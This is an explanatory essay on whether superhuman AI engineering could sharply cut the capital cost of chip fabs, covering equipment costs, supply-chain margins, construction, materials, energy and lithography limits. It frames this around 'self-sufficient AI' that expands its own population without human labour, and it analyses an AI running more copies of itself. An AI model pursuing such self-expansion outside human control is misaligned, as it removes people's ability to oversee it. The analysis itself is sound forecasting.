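# Could Superhuman Engineering Collapse the Capital Cost of Chip Fabs and Factories?

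## What a fab or factory costs today, and what "collapse" would mean

The capital cost of a factory is what its owner spends on buildings, machines and installation before the plant produces anything. Few industries have higher capital costs than chip-making. A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. A new fab for the most advanced chips costs $10 billion to $20 billion or more.

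These costs come up in arguments about how far advanced AI could change the physical world, and how soon. AI systems run on chips, chips come from fabs, and fabs depend on mines, power stations and machinery makers. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could run all of this itself. Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes "self-sufficient AI" as systems so well integrated with factories, mines, fabs and robots that they could maintain and expand their own population without human labour. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robots and self-driving cars, would guess fifty years.

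The obvious way to price such an industry is to multiply the current cost of a plant by the number of plants needed. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein did this for Elon Musk's goal of making enough chips each year to draw one terawatt of power. They estimated a cost of $5 trillion for up to 358 fabs, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX files for $55 billion semiconductor fab in rural Texas*. At 358 fabs, that is about $14 billion each, an ordinary price for the 2020s.

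That estimate is reasonable if the builder resembles the firms that build fabs today. It may be a poor estimate for a builder with superhuman engineering, meaning design and process development well beyond the best human teams in quality as well as speed. Such a builder might pay far less for the same plant, or might want a different plant. The size of the saving depends on what the money is spent on.

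### What happens inside a fab

A fab starts with a wafer of extremely pure silicon and builds the chip upward, layer by layer. Nenni, in *How to Build a $20 Billion Semiconductor Fab*, sorts the work into four operations, which the fab repeats over and over:

- Layering, or deposition, adds a film of insulating, conducting or semiconducting material, in some cases a single layer of atoms.
- Patterning cuts a shape into that film. A machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive material, shines light onto it through a mask (a glass or quartz plate that carries the pattern) and washes the exposed parts away. Corrosive liquid or plasma then etches the areas left bare.
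- Doping fires ions into the silicon to change how well it conducts.
- Heating repairs the crystal that the ions have damaged, and also hardens the light-sensitive coating.

Lithography, or printing with light, is the best-known of these steps. The most advanced version, EUV lithography, uses extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Between these steps, other machines polish the wafer flat, clean it 200 times or more and inspect it for defects. Early integrated circuits needed five to ten masks and a few dozen steps, while a leading-edge chip may need 80 masks or more and thousands of steps.

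A fab needs many machines because each wafer goes through many steps. Most machines do one kind of job, and a wafer returns to the same kind of machine dozens of times. Suppose a fab starts 50,000 wafers a month and exposes each one 80 times. That makes four million exposures a month, or about 5,600 an hour. If one lithography machine can expose 200 wafers an hour, the fab needs 28 of them running nonstop, and it needs similar fleets for deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection. (The wafer count and machine speed are round numbers for illustration.) Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* puts a typical fab at 1,200 production tools and 1,500 pieces of utility equipment.

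The number of steps also explains why fabs need such precision. Small errors at each step compound to lower the yield, which is the share of chips on a wafer that work. If a chip passes through 1,000 steps and each step spoils one chip in a thousand, only 37% survive, compared with 90% if each step spoils one in ten thousand. A speck of dust or a flicker in the voltage can spoil a chip, so a large part of a fab owner's spending goes toward preventing such disturbances.

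### The bill

Intel puts the cost of a typical fab at about $10 billion, and building one takes 6,000 workers three to five years. Fabs for the newest process nodes (generations of chip-making technology, named for nominal sizes such as 3 nm) cost more. Nenni puts the cost of two Intel fabs in Arizona at $15 billion each and gives a projected $25 billion for Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, has committed $165 billion to six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre in Arizona. Dividing the whole sum among the fabs gives an upper limit of $27.5 billion each, on average.

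Musk's Terafab, a joint project of SpaceX and Tesla, has pushed the quoted figures much higher. The price was $20 billion when Musk announced the project in March 2026. In May, SpaceX applied to Grimes County, Texas, for a tax abatement and estimated $55 billion for the initial phases and $119 billion for the full build-out. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Flags at Least $55 Billion Investment in Chip Plant* (2026) treats the $55 billion as a minimum. LaPedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, gives "$55 billion or more" as the cost of a leading-edge fab, in place of the popular $20 billion.

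That reading seems too strong, because the $55 billion is an early estimate for something much larger than one fab. Musk aims to combine logic chips, memory and advanced packaging on one site, according to a news report carried by SemiWiki, while companies usually build separate plants for these. SpaceX also expects the finished complex to exceed 100 million square feet. The firms had committed $16.8 billion by August, according to TechRadar's *SpaceX is spending $16.8 billion on a Texas chip fab*. The list of partners is also unsettled. Intel joined in April, and Musk confirmed talks with TSMC on October 3, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026). SpaceX's filing gave no yearly wafer output to compare with the $55 billion. A fair round number for a single leading-edge fab is still $20 billion.

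Machines account for 70% to 80% of a fab's cost, according to Quartz, which draws on an analysis by the newsletter Construction Physics. The share can be lower for individual projects, such as Samsung's Taylor plant, where an earlier, lower figure of $17 billion included $11 billion for machinery (about 65%) and $6 billion for construction. If machines make up three-quarters of the cost of Intel's typical fab, its 1,200 tools average about $6 million each. That average falls within the price range in Silicon Saxony's *Why are semiconductor factories so expensive*, which runs from half a million euros to 15 million or more.

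Lithography machines cost far more than that average. ASML, a Dutch company and the only supplier of EUV machines, sells the standard model for about $180 million and its successor, which prints finer detail, for $380 million to $400 million. LaPedus expects a possible later generation to cost $1 billion. TSMC has no plans to use the $400 million model even for the node it will introduce in 2029, and LaPedus cites the cost as one likely reason.

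No single item, including lithography, makes up half the cost of a fab. Quartz puts lithography at about a fifth of the cost of a plant. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that it accounts for about 22% of wafer-processing equipment sales, and accuses ASML of overstating the share. Deposition and etching machines together account for 40% to 50% of equipment spending, and inspection, cleaning, doping and other equipment make up the remainder.

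The building accounts for the other 20% to 30% of the cost, and little of that goes on walls and roof. Close to two-thirds goes on services such as air handling, exhaust and ultra-pure water, compared with less than a fifth in a family house. Services therefore make up roughly 13% to 20% of the cost of the whole plant, and the rest of the building at most 10%. Three of the four levels in an Intel fab exist to support the cleanroom, the hall where the wafers are. In the most advanced plants, a cubic metre of cleanroom air is allowed at most ten particles about the size of a virus. The strictest standard for floors limits vibration to 3.12 micrometres per second, and builders meet such limits by separating the slab under the machines from the surrounding structure.

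A new car assembly plant, a more ordinary kind of large factory, usually costs between one and several billion dollars. Its tolerances are thousands of times looser than a fab's, and workers' breath doesn't ruin the product. A large fab can also draw 100 megawatts of electricity, more than many car factories or oil refineries, and it needs its own plant to purify millions of gallons of water a day.

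In its third-quarter *World Fab Forecast* (2026), SEMI, the trade association of the chip equipment industry, predicts that fab owners worldwide will spend $159 billion on equipment in 2026, 29% more than in 2025, and $180 billion in 2027. Such forecasts have become outdated quickly. For fabs that use 300-millimetre wafers, the standard size for modern chips, SEMI (2025) expected $116 billion of spending in 2026, but the more recent SEMI figure that Quartz cites is $133 billion. Bernstein's $5 trillion equals about thirty years of world equipment spending at the 2026 rate.

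### Dearer plants, cheaper transistors

Around 1970 a fab cost about $4 million, or $31 million in 2024 dollars. A $20 billion fab is about 650 times as expensive after inflation. Rock's law holds that the cost of a fab doubles every four years. It fits well up to 2015, when the largest plants reached about $14 billion, but less well since. Doubling every four years from then would put a single fab at more than $90 billion in 2026. Quartz counts TSMC's $165 billion campus as a match for the law, but that sum covers six fabs.

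As fabs became more expensive, the cost per transistor fell. The first transistor radio, in 1954, contained four transistors at $2.50 each, or about $29 each in 2024 dollars. Nenni compares them with a recent $650 AMD processor that has 9.9 billion transistors. He estimates that the cost per transistor fell by a factor of about 300 million, though his prices give a factor of around 440 million. Owners accepted each rise in plant costs because the number of transistors each plant made rose much faster.

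This makes price per plant a bad guide to whether chip-making capital is getting cheaper. The better measure is capital intensity, the capital cost per unit of yearly output:

capital intensity = C ÷ (W × n × y)

Here C is the capital cost of the plant, W the number of wafers it processes in a year, n the number of chips on each wafer and y the yield. A $20 billion fab that processes 600,000 wafers a year has a capital intensity of about $33,000 per wafer a year. If its engineers raise the yield from 45% to 90%, the capital behind each working chip halves, even though the building and machines cost the same. Faster machines also reduce the capital per chip, by raising W. A fab that costs twice as much but makes four times as many equivalent chips needs half as much capital per chip.

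The capital cost of capacity also depends on the unit used to measure it. SEMI expects world fab capacity to grow by only 5% in 2026, despite the record spending. This must be partly because much of the money pays for machines that put more transistors on a wafer, which a count of wafers doesn't capture. If an AI system's goal is to run more copies of itself, the natural unit is computing power. Bernstein's estimate is already roughly in that form, since $5 trillion for a terawatt a year is $5 of capital for every watt of chips a year. At that rate, the full $119 billion Terafab would produce about 24 gigawatts of chips a year, a little over 2% of Musk's target.

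### What would count as a collapse

"Cost" can mean at least three things here, and they may not all fall together. The money price is what a buyer pays, including suppliers' profits and everyone's wages. The real resource cost is the material, energy, labour and machine time that go into the plant and everything in it. The third is the time from the decision to build until the new plant reaches full output, including the time suppliers need to make its machines.

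If a single AI system controlled an industry, money prices would matter little, since the industry could supply itself and pay no one a margin. It would still need steel, mirrors and electricity. Time would probably matter most, because the industry could grow only as fast as its capital could produce more capital. Money can save only so much time at present. Even a customer with unlimited funds would have had to wait for an EUV machine in 2024, when ASML sold 44, barely more than the 40 or so it sold in 2021, despite years of promises to raise production.

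The size of the cost reduction matters as much as its kind. The table applies three different reductions to a $20 billion fab and to Bernstein's total, with output held fixed.

| Fall in capital cost | A $20 billion fab | Bernstein's $5 trillion | What the new fab price buys today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | $10 billion | $2.5 trillion | Intel's typical fab |
| 10-fold | $2 billion | $500 billion | a car assembly plant |
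| 100-fold | $200 million | $50 billion | one standard EUV machine |

Halving capital costs would help any chipmaker but wouldn't change the overall situation much. A tenfold fall could begin to be called a "collapse", since Bernstein's programme would then cost about as much as the world now spends on fab equipment in three years. After a hundredfold fall, the programme would cost less than SpaceX's estimate for the initial phases of Terafab.

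If the building cost nothing, the owner would save 20% to 30% of the fab's capital cost. If the lithography machines were free as well, the saving would reach 40% to 50%, which would at most halve the cost. For a tenfold fall, nearly every kind of machine would have to become much cheaper, or each machine would have to do much more work. For a hundredfold fall at fixed output, the entire plant would have to cost about as much as one EUV machine does now, so the builder would have to make such machines for a tiny fraction of today's price or do without them.

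Falls of this order have precedents among mass-produced goods. The price of solar panels has dropped by about 20% with every doubling of cumulative capacity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies that rate to robots. If cumulative production grows 100,000-fold, which is 16.6 doublings, the cost of a robot falls by about 97.5%, or forty-fold. This calculation is hard to apply directly to fabs. SEMI lists about 1,600 fabs and production lines worldwide, including future ones, and a 100,000-fold increase would mean 160 million, which is not realistic. The parts and machines inside fabs can be produced in larger numbers than fabs themselves.

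How much of the cost can fall also depends on the kind of AI. An AI that does expert work faster would finish the drawings for a fab in weeks, write the control software and monitor the machines at night, all for little money. The fab would be much like today's, but built sooner and somewhat more cheaply. Superhuman engineering would change the design itself, with fewer steps, machines that tolerate dirtier air, or a way of making chips that no human team has thought of. Cheap expert labour alone could leave most of a fab's physical requirements in place, and we can't judge what superhuman engineering would achieve from estimates that assume only faster expert work.

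Lee's doubts apply to both. He asks whether people are the bottleneck in a fab, since the machines might run no faster without them. Cotra answers that the gain would come mainly from building more fabs, which chipmakers are not doing fast enough to meet demand. Lee also thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. His reason is that much of the knowledge about particular machines and settings exists only in the heads of the people who run them. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on that knowledge, and that a more general intelligence could recover it by trial and error. If she is right, know-how is a temporary obstacle, and the remaining constraint is the material and time the trials require.

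Expectations fall roughly into three groups. The most optimistic view is that costs would fall by orders of magnitude because a superintelligence could use existing industry to build better machines, then use those to build better ones still, as If Anyone Builds It's *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization* describes. A middle view is that costs would fall severalfold and industrial capital would reproduce itself in about a year. This is close to the rate that Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates for a fully automated economy using American production methods of 2017. The sceptical view is that physical processes would keep chip-making near its present trends, since experiments, construction and each new generation of machines take time that thinking cannot remove. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives this view some support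 by arguing that there is probably a minimum time for each round of improvement.

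## How much of the price is wages, profit and local conditions

When a fab owner buys an etching machine, the toolmaker pays its own staff, keeps a profit and spends much of the rest on parts such as pumps, valves and power supplies. The pump maker divides its income in a similar way, and so does the foundry that casts the pump's housing. If we trace the payments far enough down the supply chain, nearly all of them end up as wages or profit, and the remainder pays for ore, fuel and land.

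If AI did every job along the supply chain for little money, most of the wages in the price would disappear. Profits might disappear too, but that is less certain, and the size of the saving depends heavily on whether they do.

### Adding up the tiers

Take an invented supply chain in which every firm divides its income in the same proportions. Out of each $100 it receives, it pays $30 in wages, keeps $25 as profit, buys $40 of parts and spends $5 on raw materials, energy and land. The firms that sell the $40 of parts pay 30% of it, or $12, in wages. Their own suppliers receive $16 and pay $4.80 in wages, and so on down the chain:

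total wages = 30 + 12 + 4.8 + 1.92 + … = 30 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 50

The same calculation gives about $42 of profit and $8 of raw inputs. The toolmaker's own payroll is 30% of the price, but wages across all tiers of the supply chain add up to half.

Real supply chains branch, and they also loop, since chips go into the machines that make chips. The economist Wassily Leontief devised a method that handles both. It starts from a table, A, with a row and a column for every industry. The entry in row i and column j is the amount of industry i's product that industry j buys to make one dollar of its own output. Leontief's total-requirements matrix is then

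L = (I − A)⁻¹ = I + A + A² + A³ + …

The identity matrix I stands for the product itself, A for its direct inputs, A² for the inputs of those inputs, and so on. If w is a row listing each industry's direct wages per dollar of output, wL gives all the wages embedded in a dollar of each product. In the invented chain, A is the single number 0.4 and L is 1.67.

Applying this to national statistics can overstate profit, because the usual tables count purchases of long-lived machinery as investment and leave them out of A. The foundry's furnace therefore doesn't appear among its bought inputs, and the foundry pays for it out of what the table records as profit. Some of that recorded profit is wages paid to furnace builders.

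Suppose AI labour costs 8% of the human wage, so the $50 of wages in a $100 price becomes $4. If the $42 of profit also disappears, the price falls to about $12, roughly an eighth of the original. If the profit stays, the price falls only to $54, more than half of the original.

Profit might remain part of the price because some of it reflects a real cost. Somebody paid for the pump factory years before it sold any pumps, and in the meantime the steel and labour that went into it could not be used for anything else. An AI system that owned the whole chain would pay no dividends, but it would still have to tie up machines while it waited for the factory's output.

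It is unlikely that the profit would stay at exactly $42, though, because the pump factory would itself become cheaper to build. A more natural assumption is that each tier needs a certain rate of return, r, on what it spends. The price is then

p = (w + m)(1 + r) ÷ [1 − 0.4(1 + r)]

where w is the tier's own wage bill and m its raw inputs. A profit of $25 on costs of $75 is a return of one-third. If that rate persists after wages have fallen to 8%, the price drops to $21, nearly fivefold. The required return could also rise. In an industry that was growing very fast, capital stuck in a half-finished machine would be missing out on that growth, so waiting would cost more than it does now. The table includes a case in which the required return doubles.

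| Assumption | Wages | Profit | Raw inputs | Price | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labour | $50 | $42 | $8 | $100 | |
| AI labour, no profit | $4 | $0 | $8 | $12 | 8.1-fold |
| AI labour, same rate of return | $4 | $9 | $8 | $21 | 4.7-fold |
| AI labour, double the rate of return | $4 | $25 | $8 | $37 | 2.7-fold |
| AI labour, same sum of profit | $4 | $42 | $8 | $54 | 1.9-fold |

The last row best describes suppliers who are still paying off plants that they built at the old prices. The eightfold fall requires capital to be free, which seems too optimistic for any builder that has other uses for its machines. Something like the middle rows looks more plausible to begin with. (All the rows hold raw inputs at $8. That is a simplification, because mines and power companies pay wages too.)

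### Margins in the chip equipment industry

Company accounts show how large profits are near the top of the real supply chain. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of making the goods. Operating margin is the share left after also subtracting the cost of research, sales and administration. The table gives recent quarterly figures for three makers of fab equipment and for TSMC, which buys such equipment.

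| Company | Gross margin | Research, sales and administration | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | 57.5% | 13% | 44.4% |
| Lam Research | 52.3% | 12% | 40.0% |
| Applied Materials | 50.6% | 15% | 35.3% |
| TSMC | 66.4% | 8% | 58.7% |

The ASML figures are for the third quarter of 2026 and come from RTTNews' *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook; Warns About Supply Constraints* (2026). TSMC's are for the same quarter and come from The Tribune's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026). Lam Research (2026), an American company that makes deposition and etching machines, reported its own figures for the quarter to 27 September. The figures for Applied Materials, its larger competitor, come from Zacks' *AMAT Q4 Earnings Beat on Record Semiconductor Systems Sales*. They cover the last quarter of the company's 2026 financial year and leave out some one-off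 costs.

ASML spent €4.7 billion on research in 2025, about 14% of its €32.7 billion in sales, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. The share was the same in the second quarter of 2026, when it spent €1.3 billion out of €9.3 billion in sales, according to its *Q2 2026 financial results* (2026). The table's middle column also includes sales and administration, so the other firms' research shares must be smaller than the figures there. TSMC's share is therefore less than 8% of revenue, though 8% of its revenue that quarter was still $3.6 billion.

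The operating margins are all well above the 25% in the invented chain. If machines make up three-quarters of the cost of the $20 billion fab, they cost $15 billion, of which about $4 billion is for lithography. At ASML's margin, $1.8 billion of that $4 billion is operating profit. Applied's division that sells chip-making machines has an operating margin of 39%, close to Lam's. If the other toolmakers have similar margins, their profit on the remaining $11 billion is $4.3 billion. That brings the toolmakers' total profit to about $6 billion, more than the building costs.

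But removing that $6 billion would reduce the price of the fab by only 30%. A severalfold fall has to come from the wages and profits further down the supply chain, which are harder to see. For a rough estimate of these in the price of an ASML machine, we can count the 13% of revenue spent on research, sales and administration as wages, and assume the remaining 42.5% all goes to suppliers who resemble the invented chain. The price is then 34% wages, 62% profit and under 4% raw inputs. With AI labour at 8% of the wage, the price would fall sixteenfold if all the profit vanished, but only 1.5-fold if all of it stayed. The high margins widen the range of possible price falls in both directions.

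TSMC's profit margin isn't part of the price of a fab, except through the few chips inside the machines. It matters to anyone who buys finished chips for computing power, because 59 cents of every dollar TSMC receives is operating profit. An AI company that used TSMC's chip prices to judge the cost of running its own fab would therefore overestimate how much it costs to make a chip.

The consultancy McKinsey tries to separate the part of this profit that pays for capital from the part that comes from having few competitors. It calculates economic profit, which is what a company earns beyond its cost of capital. In 2024 the top 5% of semiconductor companies, led by Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom and ASML, made $147 billion of economic profit (McKinsey also gives $159 billion). The middle 90% made $5 billion in total, or about $17 million each, and the bottom 5% lost $37 billion.

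So for most firms in the industry, profit roughly equals the cost of capital, which a builder who took over their work would also have to pay in some form. The exceptions are a few firms that are very hard to replace. McKinsey's sample consists of chip companies, so it doesn't show what the makers of pumps and castings earn. But those suppliers mostly face more competition than ASML, so their margins are unlikely to be as high.

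### The same building in two countries

Most of the wages in a fab's cost go to the people who build the plant and make its machines, because few people work in the finished plant. The consultancy BCG expected operating labour costs in new fabs to stay fairly stable even as other running costs rose, since leading-edge fabs are already highly automated. Replacing the remaining staff with robots would barely affect the capital cost.

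In construction, by contrast, on-site pay may be about half the cost of the building. Intel's typical $10 billion fab takes 6,000 workers three to five years. If all 6,000 worked for four years at an assumed full cost of $100,000 a year each, their pay would come to $2.4 billion. The whole building should cost only $2 billion to $3 billion, so 6,000 is more likely the peak than the average. An average of 3,000 would bring on-site pay to $1.2 billion. The ducts, pipes and steel made elsewhere include further wages, so the building depends on labour at least as much as the invented chain does.

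The price of that labour, and of much else in construction, varies greatly by place. Wendell Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer, told investors in January 2023 that the building and facilities of a fab can cost four to five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan. He attributed the gap to labour, permits, health and safety rules, recent inflation and the cost of learning to build somewhere new. Exyte, a German company that builds fabs, has said that building one in the United States costs about twice as much as in Taiwan and takes 38 months rather than 19.

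BCG's explanation of construction costs is consistent with both figures. Few companies can install gas and chemical lines clean enough for a fab. The United States and parts of Europe had built few fabs for years, so few people there had the experience, and a company may have to bring in specialists from other regions. BCG reported in 2023 that American construction prices had risen 6% a year since 2021. Extending an existing site can save one to two years compared with building on empty land, and a fab next to other fabs can share suppliers and technicians. Taiwan has far more sites with these advantages.

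The cleanroom has to meet the same standards in both countries, so physics doesn't explain the gap. If anything, Taiwan is the harder place to build, because fabs there need extra protection against frequent earthquakes. The comparison is good evidence that at least half the price of an American fab building reflects skills, rules and organisation. Superhuman engineering could supply the missing skills, but it would have less effect on permits and limits on working hours unless governments changed them.

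Subsidies complicate the comparison because they reduce what a fab's owner pays, with taxpayers covering the difference, but not the steel and labour that go into the fab. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 introduced a tax credit of up to 25% of eligible capital spending, and a law of July 2025 raised it to 35% for plants and machines that enter service from 2026. Taiwan's law of January 2023 gives only 5% on equipment, but its science parks also offer cheap land, water and electricity, and sometimes faster approvals.

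Location affects the cost of the whole plant much less than the cost of the building, because the machines come from the same suppliers wherever the plant is built. Suppose a $20 billion American fab includes $5 billion for the building and its services. At Huang's ratio, the same building in Taiwan would cost $1 billion to $1.25 billion, which would cut the total by about a fifth. At Exyte's ratio, the saving would be an eighth. Building in Taiwan would also save 19 months, according to Exyte's figures, and a builder in a hurry might value that more than the money.

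### Buying machines or making them

The calculations so far are based on the assumption that a supplier's prices fall when its costs do. That only happens when customers can buy elsewhere or when supply catches up with demand. In 2026, neither is true of advanced chip-making machines. ASML told investors in October that its planned output for 2027 and 2028 won't fully meet demand. Some customers already want to place orders for 2029 and 2030. ASML had planned to raise capacity by 30% for 2028 and is looking for ways to exceed that.

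Equipment makers' margins have risen, as one would expect. According to RTTNews, ASML's operating margin rose from 32.8% to 44.4% in a year. Its quarterly sales rose by €4.1 billion, and €2.7 billion of the increase became operating profit. Higher prices cannot account for all of that, because ASML also spread its research and administration costs over more sales and sold many upgrades for machines customers already owned. The effect of prices is clearer at Applied Materials, where Zacks attributes a rise of 2.5 percentage points in gross margin to higher prices and a more profitable mix of products.

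If AI then took over all of ASML's research, sales and administration at no cost, the company's expenses would fall by 13% of revenue. As long as customers were waiting for machines, ASML would have little reason to lower its prices, and its operating margin could rise from 44% to 57%. Cheap AI labour might even raise machine prices for a while, if it made computing power more valuable and so increased the demand for fabs.

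Shortages can also arise among a toolmaker's suppliers. In Asianet Newsable's *LRCX Stock Tumbles Overnight Despite Record Profits*, Lam's finance chief says that supply constraints pushed some shipments due in December into the following March. Its chief executive says that demand is growing faster for some of Lam's suppliers than for Lam itself, but he expects to catch up soon. If such a shortage lasted, the supplier of the scarce part could raise its price, and the toolmaker's customers might end up paying for that as well.

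A builder who makes its own machines avoids these margins, but only for the tiers it takes over. The invented chain shows how much this matters. Suppose the builder uses AI labour at 8% of the wage and takes no profit, but still buys everything below a certain tier at today's prices:

| Tiers the builder takes over | Cost of a $100 machine | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Final assembly only | $47 | 2.1-fold |
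| Two tiers | $26 | 3.8-fold |
| Three tiers | $18 | 5.6-fold |
| All tiers | $12 | 8.1-fold |

A builder that took over only the final assembly of EUV machines would still depend on ASML's 5,100 suppliers. Most of the saving comes from the first three tiers, but these could include thousands of specialised firms. The builder would also have to equip each new workshop before it made anything, at first at today's prices. A company that wants one fab in 2029 would probably do better to join ASML's queue. Making the machines becomes attractive for a builder that wants hundreds of fabs and can spread the cost of the workshops over them.

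### What a copier gets for free

Research is a large expense for incumbents such as ASML, but a builder copying their machines could skip part of it. With the complete designs, it could build today's machines without repeating the failed experiments behind them. It would save less if it wanted to build better machines, because it would have to do new research of its own.

Designs also leave out much of what a fab's engineers know, because they have never written it down. Lee and Cotra disagree about this tacit knowledge, and BCG's findings on construction suggest that it is worth a lot of money. Established chipmakers with experienced staff and partners build faster and more cheaply than newcomers, but they lose some of that advantage when they build their first large plant in a new region.

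TSMC's latest results contain a similar hint about production. Its gross margin fell between the second and third quarters of 2026, despite record profit, because it shipped more chips made with its new 2 nm process, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). These chips brought in only 8% of its wafer revenue. TSMC developed the process and employs the people who know it best, but the early output earned a lower margin than its older products. Part of the difference is the cost of new machines, and part is probably the cost of learning to run them well, which a company copying from perfect drawings would also face.

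Toolmakers are starting to record some of this know-how as data. More than 37,000 process chambers, the sealed vessels in which machines treat wafers, now use Applied's AIx monitoring software, and the number of connected machines is growing by more than 20% a year. An AI trained on such records could learn how thousands of machines behave under different settings without spoiling any wafers. But an outside builder would need access to the records, which Applied and its customers have good reason to keep from a competitor.

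## What matter, energy and precision require

In the invented supply chain, ore, fuel and land made up $8 of every $100. A builder with nearly free labour and no need for profit would still have to pay for these, so their real share of a fab's cost matters. The weight of the machines gives a rough estimate of that share.

A standard EUV machine has 100,000 parts and weighs nearly 200 tons, according to Intel's *EUV*. That is about 180 tonnes if Intel means American tons. Reuters' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA* gives a price of $200 million, or about $1,100 per kilogram. The first machine of the newer model, High NA, weighs 150,000 kilograms, according to Bloomberg's *ASML Shows Off $380M, 165-Ton Machine Behind AI Shift*.

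| Product | Price | Weight | Price per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| High NA EUV machine | $380 million | 150 tonnes | $2,500 |
| Standard EUV machine | $200 million | 180 tonnes | $1,100 |
| Family car | $30,000 | 1.5 tonnes | $20 |
| Structural steel | | | $1 |

(The figures for the car and the steel are round numbers. The two EUV weights probably don't cover the same auxiliary equipment, since the High NA model has much larger mirrors.)

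The $200 million figure may be too low for current EUV machines. Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* gives €11.6 billion of EUV sales in 2025, and ASML counted 48 machines, four of them High NA, so the average is about €240 million per machine.

Part of that price reflects the machine's value to chipmakers rather than its production cost. In Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, ASML's management says that its latest standard model processes 220 wafers an hour, up from 160, and that the price rose to match. *ASML looks to increase prices of its Low-NA EUV tools* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company now also wants to charge for advantages other than speed. If it does, the price per kilogram will rise even though the machine contains the same metal and glass.

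### The idiot index

Elon Musk's "idiot index" is the total cost of a component divided by the cost of its raw materials. Musk began calculating it for rockets after he failed to buy one in Russia, according to Walter Isaacson's biography, which is quoted in Isegoria's *Rockets had an extremely high idiot index* (2024). Rockets had a very high index. Isaacson explains that a product with a high index could become much cheaper if someone found a more efficient way to make it.

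EUV machines also have a high index. If their materials cost $10 per kilogram on average, which allows for a good deal of aluminium, copper and special glass, the materials in a standard machine cost $1.8 million and the index is about 110.

But a high index doesn't prove that anyone can close the gap. It compares only the two ends of a process, and some of the steps in between may be unavoidable. Nearly all the value of the mirrors in an EUV machine, for example, lies in their shape, and a mirror with the wrong shape contains the same materials. The machine's price also has to recover the cost of development. ASML spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years, according to its *EUV lithography systems*. Spread over, say, 300 machines, that is €20 million each. A firm copying the machine could avoid much of this expense, though ASML could not, since it had to invent the machine.

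The index can even rise as an industry becomes more efficient. Chipmakers, for example, became more efficient by putting more work into the same small amount of material. The $650 AMD processor with 9.9 billion transistors contains about a gram of silicon, so its index is very high. The transistor radio of 1954 would have had a far lower index, although each of its transistors cost hundreds of millions of times as much.

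The index gives a lower bound on cost for a given design and given material prices. We can roughly estimate that bound for a whole fab. Suppose the 2,700 production and utility machines in Intel's typical $10 billion plant weigh an average of 10 tonnes each and their materials cost $10 per kilogram. The materials for the machines would then cost $270 million. If the building takes 50,000 tonnes of steel and 300,000 tonnes of concrete, that adds about $80 million. The total is about $350 million, or 3.5% of the cost of the plant.

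These weights are guesses, and the result could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. Still, it suggests that materials would allow a tenfold fall in the cost of a fab, even with today's designs and metal prices. A hundredfold fall looks harder and would probably require a lighter plant or cheaper metals and special glass. Those materials might become cheaper, since their price includes wages at mines and smelters, but poorer ores would raise it.

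### Energy

Making a kilogram of steel takes roughly 20 megajoules, and a kilogram of aluminium takes about ten times as much. At an average of 100 megajoules per kilogram, making the materials in a standard EUV machine takes 5 gigawatt-hours. That energy costs $400,000 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 0.2% of the price of the machine. A fab that draws 100 megawatts uses that much energy in about two days.

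Running the fab takes far more energy than making its machines. If the 100-megawatt fab starts 50,000 wafers a month, it uses about 1,460 kilowatt-hours per wafer, which costs $117. Each million gallons of water it purifies per day adds 600 gallons per wafer. The capital cost is much larger than the electricity cost. A $20 billion fab costs $33,000 per wafer of annual capacity, or about $6,700 for each wafer it makes if the plant lasts five years.

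Very little of this energy has to go into the wafer. A 300-millimetre wafer weighs about 128 grams, and heating it to 1,000°C takes 0.03 kilowatt-hours. A hundred such heatings would take 3 kilowatt-hours, a five-hundredth of what the fab uses per wafer. Much of the rest runs pumps, plasmas, cooling systems and fans. Eliminating some of these would also save money on equipment, including part of the 13% to 20% of a fab's cost that goes on services.

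Physics also limits how much computing a chip can do per joule of energy. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) start from Landauer's limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit of information. At that limit, one joule can erase at most 3 × 10²⁰ bits. They assume that each arithmetic operation erases about ten bits, which gives a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10¹³, so the ceiling is some three million times higher. They expect room for a 200-fold improvement within the current kind of chip technology.

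This matters for capital costs because AI systems need computing power, not wafers as such. If each chip did 200 times as much work per joule, the fabs in Bernstein's $5 trillion estimate would supply 200 times as much computing, provided the better chips were no harder to make. They may well be harder to make, because chips have usually become more efficient through smaller features, which are harder to print.

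### Counting photons

Neither matter nor energy seems to prevent a tenfold fall in capital cost. Precision is a more serious obstacle, most clearly in the light that prints the chip's pattern.

Light arrives in separate particles, called photons. An EUV photon carries 92 electronvolts of energy, according to *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* (2024), or about 1.47 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. The dose is the amount of light energy that falls on each unit of the wafer's surface. In ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E*, the company rates its machine's speed at a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, which is 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per square nanometre. So

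photons per square nanometre = (3 × 10⁻¹⁶) ÷ (1.47 × 10⁻¹⁷) ≈ 20

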